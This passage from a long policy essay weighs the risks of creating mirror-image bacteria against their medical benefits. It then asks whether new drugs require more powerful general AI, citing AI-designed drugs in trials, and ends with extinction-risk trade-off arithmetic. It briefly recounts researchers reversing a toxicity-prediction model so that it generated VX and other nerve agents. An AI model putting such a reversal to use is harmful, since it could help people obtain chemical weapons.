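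Outside the body, the viruses that normally kill bacteria could not infect a mirror bacterium. Many of the microbes that eat bacteria might be unable to digest it, and most natural antibiotics might not work on it. It could then spread like an invasive species and repeatedly expose people, crops and wildlife to infection. Mirror-image antibiotics might help some patients, but they could not be used to treat whole ecosystems. Adamala and colleagues could not rule out lethal infections in a substantial fraction of plant and animal species, including humans.

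### Scientists who changed their minds

Scientists raised the danger in *Science* as early as 1992, but funders still supported the idea. In 2019 the U.S. National Science Foundation gave the University of California, San Diego, and Yale two grants totaling nearly $4 million. The aim, according to the Congressional Research Service (2025), was to "design, construct, and safely deploy synthetic mirror cells". The European Union and China also funded work on mirror life, according to *'Mirror life is a very, very bad idea'* (Ireland, 2026).

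The appeal of mirror bacteria was partly medical. Grown in a vat, they might produce mirror-image drugs much as ordinary bacteria produce insulin, and no natural virus could infect them.

Some of the scientists who issued the 2024 warning had regarded a mirror bacterium as a long-term goal, and most of the group at first doubted that it could be a major risk. They changed their minds after examining the evidence, which they set out in a 299-page technical report. "Confronting Risks of Mirror Life", the paper that carried the warning, recommended that nobody create mirror organisms unless compelling evidence emerges that they would not be extraordinarily dangerous, and that funders refuse to support attempts.

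Adamala and colleagues' recommendation covers bacteria with built-in safeguards, such as a need for a nutrient found only in the laboratory. These safeguards might fail through evolution or human error. They also thought that once somebody had made a safe version, others could fairly easily make one without the safeguards. The reassurance about *E. coli* K-12 in the 1970s had the same weakness.

### What medicine would lose

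Adamala and colleagues considered the foreseeable benefits of mirror bacteria "limited". They thought mirror-image molecules were worth pursuing as drugs and research tools, but said chemists could make them without a living mirror organism. They also mentioned a more speculative use, treating patients with living mirror cells, and again found that other approaches were available.

Mirror-image drugs can be made without mirror bacteria. Chemists routinely make mirror-image peptides (short chains of amino acids) and the building blocks of mirror-image DNA. Biologists have also made mirror-image enzymes that copy mirror-image DNA. A ban on mirror organisms would not affect this work.

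Larger molecules are expensive to make. Chemists build a peptide by adding one amino acid at a time, and each addition fails in a small share of the chains. If 99% of additions succeed, about 60% of chains with 50 amino acids come out right, but only about 5% of chains with 300 do. Chemists have ways around this and have made some large mirror proteins, but the Centre for Future Generations still describes scaling up as a bottleneck. Bacteria make long proteins cheaply, so without mirror bacteria, medicine would mainly lose a cheaper way to make large mirror-image drugs.

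That loss would also lie far in the future. *Mirror Microbes Could End All Life on Earth*, in The Scientist, reports an estimate that creating mirror microbes would take ten to 30 years and cost about half a billion dollars. *A Policymaker's Guide to Mirror Life* (Kalra, Nicotra and colleagues, 2026) gives the same range of years. The fair comparison is therefore between mirror bacteria and the chemistry of the late 2030s or later, which could improve considerably if the half a billion dollars were spent on it instead. The saving would also matter to patients only if large mirror-image proteins prove to be good medicines.

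Basic science would lose something too. A working mirror cell would show that life can be built from molecules of the opposite handedness, and might help explain why known life isn't. But researchers can study much of this question with mirror-image molecules alone.

Adamala and colleagues did not estimate the size of the loss, which would be hard to do for drugs that don't exist. Suppose, generously, that mirror bacteria would save 10,000 lives a year by making drugs much cheaper. If they could also cause a catastrophe that killed a billion people, the lives saved would outnumber the expected deaths only if the risk of that catastrophe were below 1 in 100,000 a year, and nobody can show that it is that low.

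At the 2025 workshop, the virologist Michael Imperiale proposed questions for judging any risky experiment, including whether a safer one could solve the same problem. Gerald Epstein of RAND, an American research institute, replied that these questions were not enough "if the risk is credibly ending multicellular life on Earth". Imperiale agreed that no benefit could justify a risk that was clearly catastrophic and life-ending. Epstein's standard of a credible risk is lower than Imperiale's standard of a clear one, and critics of the warning doubt that the evidence meets even Epstein's.

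### Is the danger overstated?

The most prominent critic is Ting Zhu, a molecular biologist at Westlake University in China whose laboratory makes mirror-image molecules. In *No one's sure if synthetic mirror life will kill us all*, he says that mirror organisms are "far beyond the reach of present-day science". He and others think it is premature to call for a broad moratorium on early research that could have medical benefits. The 2024 group agreed that mirror bacteria were probably at least a decade away, so Zhu's point about the timeline concerns how urgent the rules are rather than whether anyone should make the organism.

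Other scientists question the biology, because the immune system does respond to some mirror-image material. The bacterium that causes anthrax has a coat made of right-handed amino acids, and *Mirror microbial life and the dual use dilemma* describes a vaccine that produced antibodies against this coat. The antibodies helped immune cells engulf the bacteria. The paper concludes that mammals are "not completely defenseless", though it doubts that this kind of response would be enough. *Microbial Primer* notes that some antibacterial defences do not depend on handedness, but that it is unclear what would switch them on. Another group suggested in a letter to *Science* that the immune system might recognise the mirror-image sugars on a mirror-image bacterium's surface.

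A mirror bacterium might also lack food, since it could not use many of the nutrients that ordinary bacteria eat. Adamala and colleagues replied that some nutrients have no handedness and are plentiful enough for common bacteria to grow in many natural environments and inside hosts. Participants at the workshop still disagreed about whether mirror organisms would survive outdoors, and several said there was little evidence for judging the threat.

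These objections make the worst outcome less certain, but it is still too likely. A person whose immune system responds weakly to an infection can still die of it. Researchers can test part of the question safely by exposing immune cells to mirror-image molecules, and the warning called for such experiments. But they can't observe how a mirror bacterium competes in a pond without first making one.

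### Would a ban harm useful chemistry?

Some supporters of a ban on mirror bacteria fear that it will spread to harmless work. Two synthetic biologists, a philosopher and two ethicists wrote *Building Decision Points Into Research's Slipperiest Slopes* (Evans, Callender and colleagues, 2025). All five agree that nobody should create mirror bacteria, and both biologists had signed the 2024 warning. But they thought it gave too little guidance on which earlier steps to allow. A cautious official could read it as forbidding any work that might someday help create mirror bacteria, and they write that "all biochemistry produces precursor knowledge".

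Adamala and colleagues had tried to prevent this reading. They opposed new restrictions on making mirror-image proteins and nucleic acids for other purposes, and on most research into ordinary synthetic cells. But they wanted authorities to consider monitoring sales of the building blocks of mirror DNA, which would affect legitimate buyers.

Careless definitions have caused this kind of harm before. The legal scholar Alta Charo told the workshop that many early bans on human cloning also covered laboratory work that could never have produced a baby. Some bans on fetal tissue research in the 1970s also stopped embryo research, because they defined a fetus as beginning with the fertilised egg. The biochemist Sven Klussmann, who founded a drug company, also argues in Futurism's *Unleash the Mirror Zombies* that "we should not restrict research too early". He has a professional interest in saying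 so, but Charo's examples show that the worry is reasonable.

Zhu adds that some mirror-image molecules could themselves be toxic or build up as pollutants, according to Smithsonian Magazine. But regulators already test drugs and chemicals for toxicity and persistence, and molecules are much easier to withdraw than bacteria because they cannot reproduce.

### Where to draw the line

The table compares the main proposals for where research should stop. All except the third come from Evans and colleagues, who offered them for discussion without permanently endorsing any of them.

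| Stop before anyone makes | What this would forfeit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| An ordinary ribosome from scratch | Better understanding of how cells make proteins, and stronger protein drugs | Blocks valuable work that has nothing to do with mirror life |
| A mirror ribosome | A possible source of large mirror-image drugs | Affects current research |
| A full mirror genome, or all the mirror proteins a cell would need (Adamala and colleagues) | Little that medicine now wants | Allows research to come closer to an organism |
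| A membrane enclosing mirror machinery | Work on cell-like mirror systems | So close to a mirror cell that the last steps might be hard to stop |
| A mirror cell that can reproduce | Manufacturing with living mirror cells | Few people would want to make a cell that couldn't |
| A mirror cell that can live outside the laboratory | Very little | Somebody could remove the safeguards |

Much of the disagreement is about a mirror version of the ribosome, the part of a cell that makes proteins. A mirror ribosome in a test tube might produce large mirror-image drugs cheaply, without any living organism, but a mirror cell would also need one to live. This makes it difficult to separate the medicine from the danger, which is easy to do for small molecules.

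Evans and colleagues suggested that building a mirror ribosome could be the forbidden step for now, because everyone would know if a scientist had done it. At the National Academies workshop, the biochemist Andrew Ellington also thought it might be a red line. Another participant pointed out that a mirror organism might still be technically much harder to make than a mirror ribosome, in which case stopping at the ribosome would give up a useful tool for little added safety. A ban would also affect current research, since Zhu's laboratory is trying to build a mirror ribosome.

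Lines of this kind work best with researchers who want to respect them. *A Firebreak for Mirror Life*, a reply in *Issues in Science and Technology* to Evans and colleagues, objects that their scheme pays too little attention to people who would deliberately create and release a mirror organism. Such people won't stop for a review, so a boundary helps against them only if a lot of difficult and expensive work still remains beyond it, which favours drawing it early.

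### Academies, funders and governments in 2025 and 2026

In February 2025, biologists met again at Asilomar, fifty years after the conference on gene splicing. Nearly 100 researchers supported an appeal against creating mirror life, according to Think Global Health and The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror*. Several American funders confirmed they would not pay for attempts to create it. UK Research and Innovation, the main British public funder, took the weaker step of adding mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse.

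In a draft report that July, UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on mirror life. Charo noted that UNESCO has no means of enforcing one, and warned that a moratorium without criteria for ending it is really a prohibition. Germany's Central Committee on Biological Safety acknowledged the possible risks, defended research on mirror-image drugs and supported further discussion. The National Academies hosted the September workshop at the request of Smith's organisation but did not seek a consensus. One of the planners thought it was too early to choose particular measures.

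*Mirror Life*, published in March 2026 by the UN Secretary-General's Scientific Advisory Board, rated the risks of mirror molecules as low and those of self-replicating mirror life as "extraordinarily high". It called for a global forum to define red lines. In July, *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life* (Kalra, Crawford and colleagues, 2026) urged the United States to promise never to develop mirror life, even if it suspected other countries of doing so, and to work with China on shared restraint. Its reasoning also answers the argument that others will make mirror life anyway, because a country gains nothing by being the first to make a bacterium that could endanger it as much as any other country.

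None of these statements is binding law. They do agree on the main point, that useful mirror-image molecules and self-replicating organisms need different rules.

### Deciding before anyone depends on it

When governments set out to replace weapons-grade uranium in medical isotopes, hospitals already relied on the factories that used it. By contrast, no patient takes a drug made by mirror bacteria, and no company sells one. A ban on mirror bacteria would therefore take no treatment away from anyone, and nobody would have to pay to convert factories or keep patients supplied during the change. In July 2026, Ireland knew of no research group actively trying to make a mirror organism, although Kalra, Crawford and colleagues write that some laboratories have stated that goal.

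The lack of income from mirror bacteria also makes the scientists' testimony more credible. In the disputes over uranium and flu, many who vouched for the benefits had contracts or grants at stake. Here, some of the people best placed to build a mirror bacterium said the benefits did not justify building one, and gave up a project of their own.

When people decide early, they know the least about the benefits. Somebody in 1974 might have called the foreseeable benefits of recombinant DNA limited too. But a ban on gene splicing would have closed off the whole technique, whereas a ban on mirror organisms would rule out only discoveries that need a living mirror cell. Chemists could still find unexpected uses for mirror-image molecules. Governments could also lift the ban if new evidence were reassuring, whereas Kalra, Crawford and colleagues warn that containment might become impossible with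 the first successful experiment.

This advantage may not last. If a company one day uses a mirror ribosome to make a drug that patients cannot get any other way, both the company and the patients will have a strong reason to oppose a ban on mirror ribosomes. Evans and colleagues expect that research would be harder to stop when it was close to creating a complete mirror cell, especially if scientists or companies had already invested in going further.

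## Whether new medicines need more powerful AI

No patient depends on mirror bacteria, but drug companies already use AI, and some of the drugs they designed with it have reached late trials. Hardly anyone disputes that AI can help medicine, but people disagree about which AI medicine needs. General models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, can attempt almost any task that people do on a computer. A pause, as most of its supporters describe it, would stop companies from training general models more powerful than today's. Researchers would keep the existing ones, and could go on using and building specialised systems, which do one job such as predicting the shape of a protein. The benefit of continuing is therefore whatever more powerful models would add to what medicine could achieve with these tools.

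### A century of biology in ten years

Dario Amodei, a former biologist who runs Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, gave the fullest account of AI's promise for medicine in *Machines of Loving Grace* (October 2024). He predicted that powerful AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10 years. He defined powerful AI as a system smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields. Such a system could work alone for weeks, run laboratory equipment through a computer, and operate as millions of copies, each 10 to 100 times faster than a person.

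Amodei listed what holds research back besides a lack of intelligence. Cells and animals grow at their own speed. Good data are often missing, and some biological systems are too complicated to predict. Laws and institutions, including the rules for clinical trials, slow research down, and the laws of physics cannot be broken. He thought AI would loosen some of these limits over time, for example by learning from cells in a dish what now requires experiments on live animals.

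He bases his optimism on an estimate that about one major discovery a year, usually a new technique or instrument, drives more than half of all progress in biology. Few people make these discoveries, and those who do often make several. Many of the discoveries could also have come sooner. For example, biologists knew about CRISPR, a defence system in bacteria, in the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. If a shortage of talent limits progress, millions of virtual biologists might make such discoveries ten times as fast. He doubts that they could fit a century of progress into a single year, because many experiments have to wait for the results of earlier ones.

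Amodei expected this to bring prevention or treatment of nearly all infectious diseases, a fall of 95% or more in cancer deaths, and perhaps a doubled lifespan. But he also thinks people are on track to eliminate most cancer this century at their present pace. Cancer death rates have fallen by about 2% a year for decades, and if that continued, they would fall by 64% in 50 years and by 87% in 100. So he is promising that such progress would come decades earlier. Fogel found a similar effect for the railroads, but the difference there was three months.

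More than 188,000 people die of cancer every week, according to Transformer's *Why AI won't cure cancer anytime soon*, so each month's delay to a cure for all cancers would mean around 800,000 more deaths.

Other leaders of AI companies have made vaguer versions of the promise. In a clip played on the Center for Humane Technology's podcast, Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said that "one day maybe we can cure all disease with the help of AI". Sam Altman of OpenAI wrote in September 2025 that with ten gigawatts of computing power, AI could perhaps work out how to cure cancer.

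The investor Marc Andreessen had already gone further in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023), writing that any slowing of AI "will cost lives" and that preventing an AI that would have saved people is "a form of murder". Even if AI produces cures quickly, his conclusion follows only if those cures depend on the systems that a pause would stop, and if the lives lost by waiting outweigh the risk of going on. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has tried to calculate this trade-off.

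### The promise in the politics of 2026

Officials have used the promise of new medicines mainly to support building more AI. In October 2025 the American Energy Secretary, Chris Wright, announced two supercomputers and said they could help turn most cancers into manageable conditions within "five or eight years". Trey Ideker, who leads a federally funded cancer programme, told Fortune (2025) that he expected AI and large datasets to make "a massive dent in cancer" in that time, but said that AI alone would not solve it.

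Tristan Harris, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology, recalls hearing "But it could cure cancer" around a Senate forum on AI. He thinks the hope of a cure makes every reason for slowing down seem minor to people whose relatives have had the disease. Charles Schumer, who hosted the forum, had heard a similar argument from Burr about isotopes in 2005.

The medical argument was much less prominent when Amodei called for slower AI development in September 2026. Donald Trump and House Speaker Mike Johnson both rejected the idea and talked about China. Johnson said that if Congress rushed to regulate, "we will lose the race to China", according to WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026). Altman sided with Amodei and said that no amount of competitive pressure "should justify recklessness", the Associated Press' *Trump dismisses new AI guardrails* (2026) reports.

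Amodei wrote on social media that summer that talk of curing cancer was "more a cliche than it is inspiring", and that AI companies had not yet delivered the benefits they had promised. He still expected AI to produce new medicines. In June he had proposed that the government should be able to block dangerous AI and that regulators should approve AI-discovered drugs faster, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The two proposals are compatible if AI can still produce those medicines under some restraint, which Andreessen's argument denies.

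### Drugs that AI helped to find

Transformer reported that by the summer of 2026, no drug that a company had labelled as AI-discovered was on the market. Several such drugs had reached trials in patients, and one older drug had gained a new use.

| Drug | Disease | What AI contributed | Furthest point by autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baricitinib | COVID-19 | A new use for an arthritis pill | FDA approval for COVID-19 in 2022 |
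| Zasocitinib | Psoriasis | Help with designing the molecule | FDA decision due in early 2027 |
| Rentosertib | Idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis | The target and the molecule | Phase 3 trial, announced July 2026 |
| REC-994 | Malformed blood vessels in the brain | A new use for a known compound | Dropped in 2025 after phase 2 |
| BEN-2293 | Eczema | The target | Failed in phase 2 in 2023 |

Zasocitinib has the best results. It blocks TYK2, a protein that helps drive inflammation. Takeda (2026), which owns the drug, compared it with a placebo and with apremilast, an older pill, in two large trials. After 16 weeks, 71% and 69% of patients on zasocitinib had clear or almost clear skin, compared with 32% and 30% on apremilast and 11% and 13% on placebo. Serious adverse events were more common with zasocitinib (3.0%) than with apremilast (1.5%) or placebo (under 1%). BioSpace's *Takeda’s AI-designed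 pill bests BMS’ Sotyktu in head-to-head psoriasis trial* reports that in a third trial, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of more than 35% of patients, over two and a half times the rate for Sotyktu, a pill already on sale that blocks the same protein.

This is a success, but the net benefit is fairly small. Psoriasis seldom kills, and patients have other treatments. Fierce Biotech's *Takeda clears path to FDA with phase 3 data* (2026) notes that Icotyde, a newly approved pill from Johnson & Johnson, completely cleared the skin of up to 32% of patients in its trials, about the same as zasocitinib's 25% and 33% in its first two trials. Comparisons between separate trials are unreliable, though. The label "AI-designed" is also loose, because the drug's original developer relied heavily on software that uses physics to calculate how tightly a molecule will bind to a protein.

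Rentosertib would matter more if it worked, because it is meant to treat idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, which scars the lungs. Half of patients die within about two to four years of diagnosis, and existing drugs only slow the disease. Insilico Medicine (2026) used one AI system to pick a protein called TNIK as a target and another to design a molecule that blocks it. The company then randomly assigned 71 patients in China to a placebo or one of three doses for 12 weeks. The amount of air patients could breathe out after a full breath rose by an average of 98 mL on the highest once-daily dose and fell by an average of 20 mL on placebo.

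That result comes from about 18 patients in each group, over three months, in a trial designed mainly to check safety. A few unusual patients could account for much of the difference. The phase 3 trial will follow 320 patients for a year. The chief executive of the drug's maker told reporters that rentosertib will be "the first and only of its kind" if the trial shows that it changes the course of the disease (Proffitt, 2026, *Insilico Medicine Launches Phase III Trial for AI-Developed Drug*).

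Baricitinib has probably saved the most lives of the five. In early 2020 BenevolentAI, a London company, searched its database of medical knowledge for existing drugs that might help against COVID-19, and suggested baricitinib. In a large British trial, the drug later reduced deaths among hospital patients by about an eighth. Doctors were already interested in related drugs, so somebody might have tested it anyway.

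A list of named drugs favours the ones that people have heard of, so success rates are better evidence. Madura Jayatunga and colleagues calculated these rates in *How successful are AI-discovered drugs in clinical trials?* (2024). Of 24 AI-discovered drugs that had completed phase 1, which mainly tests safety, 21 succeeded, compared with a usual rate of 40 to 65%. In phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, 4 out of 10 succeeded, which is close to the usual rate. With only ten drugs, the true rate could be anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The companies may also have picked easier problems, since Insilico itself says that many AI projects have looked for molecules that act on known targets.

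None of these drugs tests Amodei's prediction, because specialised software produced them, mostly before general models were useful in a laboratory. Transformer makes the same point about Moderna's cancer vaccine, which some people in Silicon Valley credit to the AI boom, although its first trial began before ChatGPT launched. Defenders of general AI can fairly say that drugs take so long to develop that no medicine from a 2025 model could be on sale yet. Even so, the drugs in trials today are evidence for specialised AI rather than for building more powerful general models.

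### From a target to a pharmacy

To develop a drug, scientists first choose a target, usually a protein that contributes to the disease. Chemists look for a molecule that acts on the target, and toxicologists test the molecule in animals. Doctors then test the drug in three phases: for safety in a few people, for signs of benefit in tens or hundreds of patients, and for proof of benefit in larger groups. Finally, a regulator reviews the results.

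BIO, the American biotechnology trade association, studied drug trials from 2011 to 2020. About 8% of the drugs that entered phase 1 were eventually approved, and those took 10.5 years on average from the start of phase 1 to approval. The table uses BIO's averages for the trials and the review, and Insilico's figure for the usual length of early discovery.

| Step | Typical time | What more capable AI could do |
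|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target and designing a molecule | 2.5 to 4 years | Shorten it a lot, and choose better targets |
| Safety tests in animals | 1 to 2 years | Discard toxic molecules before testing |
| Phase 1 | 2.3 years | Prepare paperwork and choose doses |
| Phase 2 | 3.6 years | Find suitable patients, and measure benefit earlier |
| Phase 3 | 3.3 years | The same, and allow smaller trials if drugs work better |
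| Regulatory review | 1.3 years | Check the data faster |

Insilico says it gets from the start of a project to a molecule ready for animal safety tests in 12 to 18 months. Even if that is right, it saves only one to three years of the roughly 15 it takes to develop a drug. Of the 31 drug candidates the company has nominated, regulators have cleared 13 for human trials, and only one has reached phase 3.

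Amodei makes a good argument that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work, so doctors need huge studies to detect a benefit and weigh it against the side effects. The statistics support him, because the number of patients a trial needs falls roughly with the square of the drug's effect. A drug that works twice as well needs about a quarter as many. He points out that regulators authorised mRNA vaccines against COVID-19 within about nine months, and he thinks a very effective drug could get through in about a year.

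But a smaller trial may not be much shorter. Ruxandra Teslo, a scientist who writes about drug development, told Transformer that raising a drug's odds of working doesn't speed up the process of proving that it works. If doctors want to know whether patients stay free of cancer for five years, they have to wait five years. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* adds that it takes time to recruit patients, satisfy unclear regulations and ship fragile vials between hospitals, however confident everyone is in the drug.

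The COVID-19 vaccines are also a poor model for cancer. Emilia Javorsky, a physician at the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the risks of AI, points out that people develop symptoms within days of catching the virus, so researchers quickly learned who was protected. Volunteers were easy to find, and scientists had already worked on mRNA technology for more than ten years.

Trials could finish sooner if a blood test or scan reliably predicted who would live longer. AI might find such a marker, but showing that it predicts survival would still require trials that run at today's speed. Every later trial for that disease could then use the marker, so AI might save little time on the first new cancer drug but a lot on later ones. In the meantime, the Petrie-Flom Center's *AI in Medicine* (2026) sensibly proposes that regulators require a randomised human trial whenever nothing else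 can settle the uncertainty.

The largest gain may come from reducing failures rather than speeding up the steps. If 8% of drugs that enter trials succeed, raising that to 16% through better choices would produce twice as many medicines from the same number of trials. Most failures come in phase 2, often because blocking the target doesn't help people even though it helped mice. Choosing the right target requires understanding human disease, and Amodei and Javorsky mainly disagree about whether greater intelligence could supply that understanding.

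### Javorsky's case against the cancer promise

Javorsky's father died of cancer more than ten years ago. When she checked the medical literature for her essay *How AI Can and Can't Cure Cancer*, she found that the survival rate for his disease had hardly changed. She argues in her interview with the Center for Humane Technology that a shortage of intelligence is not the reason.

Her first argument is that if more intelligence were enough, the surplus of trained scientists should already have produced more cures. Universities train more scientists than they can equip with laboratories, and by some estimates medical knowledge now doubles every 73 days, compared with every 50 years in the 1950s. Yet the number of new treatments has stayed roughly flat.

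This evidence is weaker than it sounds. The doubling time presumably reflects how much researchers publish, which may have little to do with how many good ideas they have. Amodei's claim is about a small number of exceptional discoveries, so the output of many underfunded scientists is a poor test of it. Researchers may also have found the easy drugs first, and without the additional scientists the number of new treatments might have fallen.

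Her argument about data is stronger. A computer can reason from the laws of physics, but nobody has comparable laws for the human body. Cancer is more than 200 diseases, and different parts of one tumour can behave differently. Many of the facts a computer would need have never been measured. Over 90% of treatments that work in mice fail in people. The United States doesn't even have a shared national collection of the cancer scans and genetic tests that hospitals already do.

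Javorsky's third argument is that institutions can keep promising drugs from reaching patients. Companies have discovered antibiotics, some of them with AI, and then abandoned them because they couldn't earn back the cost of the trials. Doctors keep a new antibiotic in reserve, and patients take it only briefly. More powerful AI would find more antibiotics, but companies would abandon those too. A government could fix the problem by paying for the drugs in advance.

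Amodei had answered part of this in his essay. He said that critics think of AI as a way to analyse existing data, while he means a virtual biologist that plans experiments, directs people and robots to do them, and invents new ways to measure things. Such a system would help produce the missing data. Many of his examples of major discoveries are measurement techniques, such as new microscopes and cheap genome sequencing.

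This reply is stronger for some measurements than for others. Robots already test many tissue samples in parallel, and scientists would learn more from each experiment if it were better planned. But Jacob Kimmel, who runs a company that studies ageing, told Transformer that robots still struggle with biological research, which requires many small decisions and delicate manual work. He thinks more intelligence would help build better robots, though that would take years too. And no laboratory can speed up measurements of how long a primate lives. A virtual biologist could therefore get around Javorsky's data problem fairly quickly in biology that can be studied in a dish, but only slowly for diseases that take decades to develop.

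The economist Tyler Cowen also finds Amodei too optimistic, and wrote in Marginal Revolution's *Dario Amodei on AI and the optimistic scenario* (2024) that human failings and legal constraints would slow progress more than Amodei expects. A participant in a LessWrong discussion, *Dario Amodei Machines of Loving Grace*, made the opposite complaint, that Amodei imagines AI as very fast human experts and ignores what far more intelligent systems might do. Amodei addresses this in a footnote to his essay, where he expects AI to keep getting smarter but thinks each increase will help science less, because other things will limit the pace.

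If Amodei is right that greater intelligence brings diminishing returns, the medical argument for superintelligence becomes weaker. AI about as capable as the best human scientists would bring most of the medical gains, and far more capable AI would add relatively little. Someone who wants superintelligence for the sake of cures has to reject this view and explain how the extra intelligence would overcome the limits imposed by clinical trials and missing data.

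Javorsky also objects to how much is now being spent on the promise. She puts spending on the race to superintelligence at more than $540 billion in 2026, over 75 times the $7.2 billion a year for the National Cancer Institute, the main American funder of cancer research. Companies that build data centres would not otherwise have given that money to cancer researchers, but the comparison does show that society could buy faster progress in other ways. One of her examples is UK Biobank, which has followed 500,000 people for about 20 years with detailed scans and blood measurements. Ordinary machine learning on such data can already detect signs of Alzheimer's disease years before symptoms appear.

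### Medical AI without superintelligence

People who want to halt the race to superintelligence often propose keeping specialised medical AI and building more of it. Their favourite example is AlphaFold, which Google DeepMind built to predict a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. Knowing the shape helps chemists design a drug that fits the protein. Finding one shape in the laboratory could take a doctoral student years. In July 2021 DeepMind released predictions for nearly every human protein, and Hassabis and a colleague later shared a Nobel Prize for the work.

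AlphaFold succeeded partly because biologists had spent decades putting protein shapes into a public archive, the Protein Data Bank, in a standard format. Javorsky therefore calls it a data story as much as an AI story. Her other examples, such as programs that read mammograms or predict whether a compound will be toxic, also depend on both. None of these programs can plan, write software or act on the internet, the abilities that worry people about general models.

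Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect superintelligence to kill everyone if anyone builds it with present methods. In *But what about the benefits of smarter-than-human AI?*, they write that it would be a great tragedy if humanity never built smarter-than-human minds, but that "now or never" is a false choice. They say delay would cost lives if superintelligence did not kill "exactly the same people". They think patients have better odds with ordinary biomedical research and narrow medical AI, and they recommend preserving the brains of people who die, in the hope that later medicine can revive them.

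The three alternatives are not equally good. Ordinary research has a long record, and specialised AI has a short but promising one. Brain preservation, like the cures expected from more powerful AI, is speculative, because nobody has ever revived a person from a preserved brain. The reply that a catastrophe would kill the same people the medicines are meant to save convinces only those who already think the catastrophe is likely. A reader who puts the chance at 1% will want to know how many of those medicines specialised AI can deliver.

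Yudkowsky and Soares add that, as far as they know, nobody has asked the sick whether they want to endanger their families for a possible cure. Emma Pierson, a computer scientist at Berkeley whom Amodei once mentored, carries a mutation that gives her a one-in-four chance of breast cancer. She wrote that she would "wait a little longer for a cure" if that let people approach the new technology more carefully. Other patients, especially those already dying, may well disagree with her.

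#### Dangers of the specialised tools

Specialised tools have dangers of their own, and toxicity prediction is the clearest case. In *Dual use of artificial-intelligence-powered drug discovery* (2022), Fabio Urbina and colleagues described taking a program they normally used to avoid poisonous drugs and reversing it to seek toxicity. In under six hours it generated 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX and new compounds that it predicted would be more poisonous. The researchers made none of them. Anyone who has a program like this can reverse it in the same way, whereas nobody can turn a mirror-image drug into a mirror bacterium.

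Still, this danger differs in kind from the one Yudkowsky and Soares fear. A list of molecules harms nobody until a chemist makes one, and the program stops when its users switch it off. Governments could limit access to the riskiest tools and check orders for dangerous chemicals or DNA. Halting superintelligence would therefore leave some danger from medical AI, but more familiar controls can reduce it.

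#### Shared chips, methods and money

The objection about shared resources is harder to assess. DeepMind, which made AlphaFold, also develops Google's general models, and AlphaFold uses a technique called attention that became prominent in language software. Medical and general AI projects can use the same engineers and chips. If investors lost interest in AI during a pause, medical projects might lose money and talent too. But a pause might also free chips and engineers for medicine, as Javorsky hopes. She says venture funding for new biotechnology is already at a ten-year low while money pours into data centres. Which effect would be larger depends on how the pause worked, and nobody seems to have measured either.

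The computing requirements are more reassuring. In their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that nobody should run more than about eight of the best AI chips of 2024 without international monitoring. That limit is very low, but judging by advertised speeds, eight such chips roughly match the hardware on which DeepMind trained the final version of AlphaFold 2 in under two weeks. The experiments that led to that version took more computing, and newer biological models are larger, so laboratories developing them would need to accept inspectors but could stay open.

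Yudkowsky and Soares ask people to avoid anything that could bring superintelligence "even incrementally closer". That wording is a problem for their proposal because methods pass so easily between fields that a strict official could apply it to the next AlphaFold. Supporters of medical AI would want the rule to name the size and purpose of the systems it forbids, for the same reason that chemists wanted the rules on mirror life to exempt mirror-image molecules.

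#### General models as scientists

The most serious objection is that general models are starting to do the scientific work themselves. In *The Virtual Lab of AI agents designs new SARS-CoV-2 nanobodies* (2025), Kyle Swanson and colleagues at Stanford gave several copies of GPT-4o, a general model from OpenAI, the roles of a lead scientist and a team of specialists. The agents discussed how to make small antibody fragments against new variants of the COVID-19 virus, then set up a procedure that combined AlphaFold with two other specialised programs. Human researchers gave occasional guidance and tested 92 of the designs in the laboratory. Two bound to recent variants better than the original fragments.

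In this experiment, the specialised programs predicted the molecules, and the general model selected which programs to use and in what order. A rule that allowed AlphaFold but banned general models would have stopped the experiment. A pause on more powerful models would still have allowed it, because the general model was GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released in 2024.

Claims about newer models are harder to check. In September 2026 Anthropic said that Claude had helped discover a new enzyme system, Reuters reported. According to *The New York Times*, a group in Copenhagen says it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If so, Claude may have contributed something useful, but it can't be credited with the whole discovery, which may not have needed it. Estimating the net benefit would require knowing how soon the Copenhagen group would have made the discovery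 without Claude.

A defender of continued development could make a stronger case by naming a step in drug discovery that neither today's models nor specialised tools can do, but that a more capable general model probably could. Choosing a drug's target is the most plausible one. It requires connecting genetics, cell biology and patients' records across thousands of papers, and most phase 2 failures begin with a bad choice of target. If more capable models could double the phase 2 success rate, a long pause would lead to many deaths, even though each drug would still spend years in trials. A pause of a year or two would do much less harm, since doctors already have more candidate drugs than they can test, and companies could spend the time learning what existing models can do.

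## How much AI risk the promised cures could justify

Suppose AI far more capable than today's would cure most diseases, and nothing else would for a long time. People would still have to decide how large a risk of extinction those cures are worth. Several authors have tried to calculate this, and their answers range from almost no risk to a 97% chance that everyone dies. They differ mostly because they count different things, and much less because they disagree about how dangerous AI is.

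### Surgery or Russian roulette

Nick Bostrom became known partly for warning that AI might wipe out humanity. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), he asks when it would be best to launch superintelligence if only the people alive today mattered.

Critics often compare AI companies' work to Russian roulette. Bostrom rejects the comparison because someone who refuses to play roulette stays safe, whereas everyone alive today will die unless medicine changes radically. He instead compares humanity to a patient with severe heart disease, who might die during an operation but will certainly die without it. Yudkowsky and Soares titled their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and Bostrom replies that one could equally say "if nobody builds it, everyone dies".

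His simplest model compares launching superintelligence at once with never launching it. People have about 40 years left on average, roughly global life expectancy minus the median age. If superintelligence ended ageing, everyone might have the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old in a rich country, about 0.07% a year. At that rate people would live another 1,400 years on average. If x is the chance that the launch kills everyone, launching raises life expectancy when

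(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

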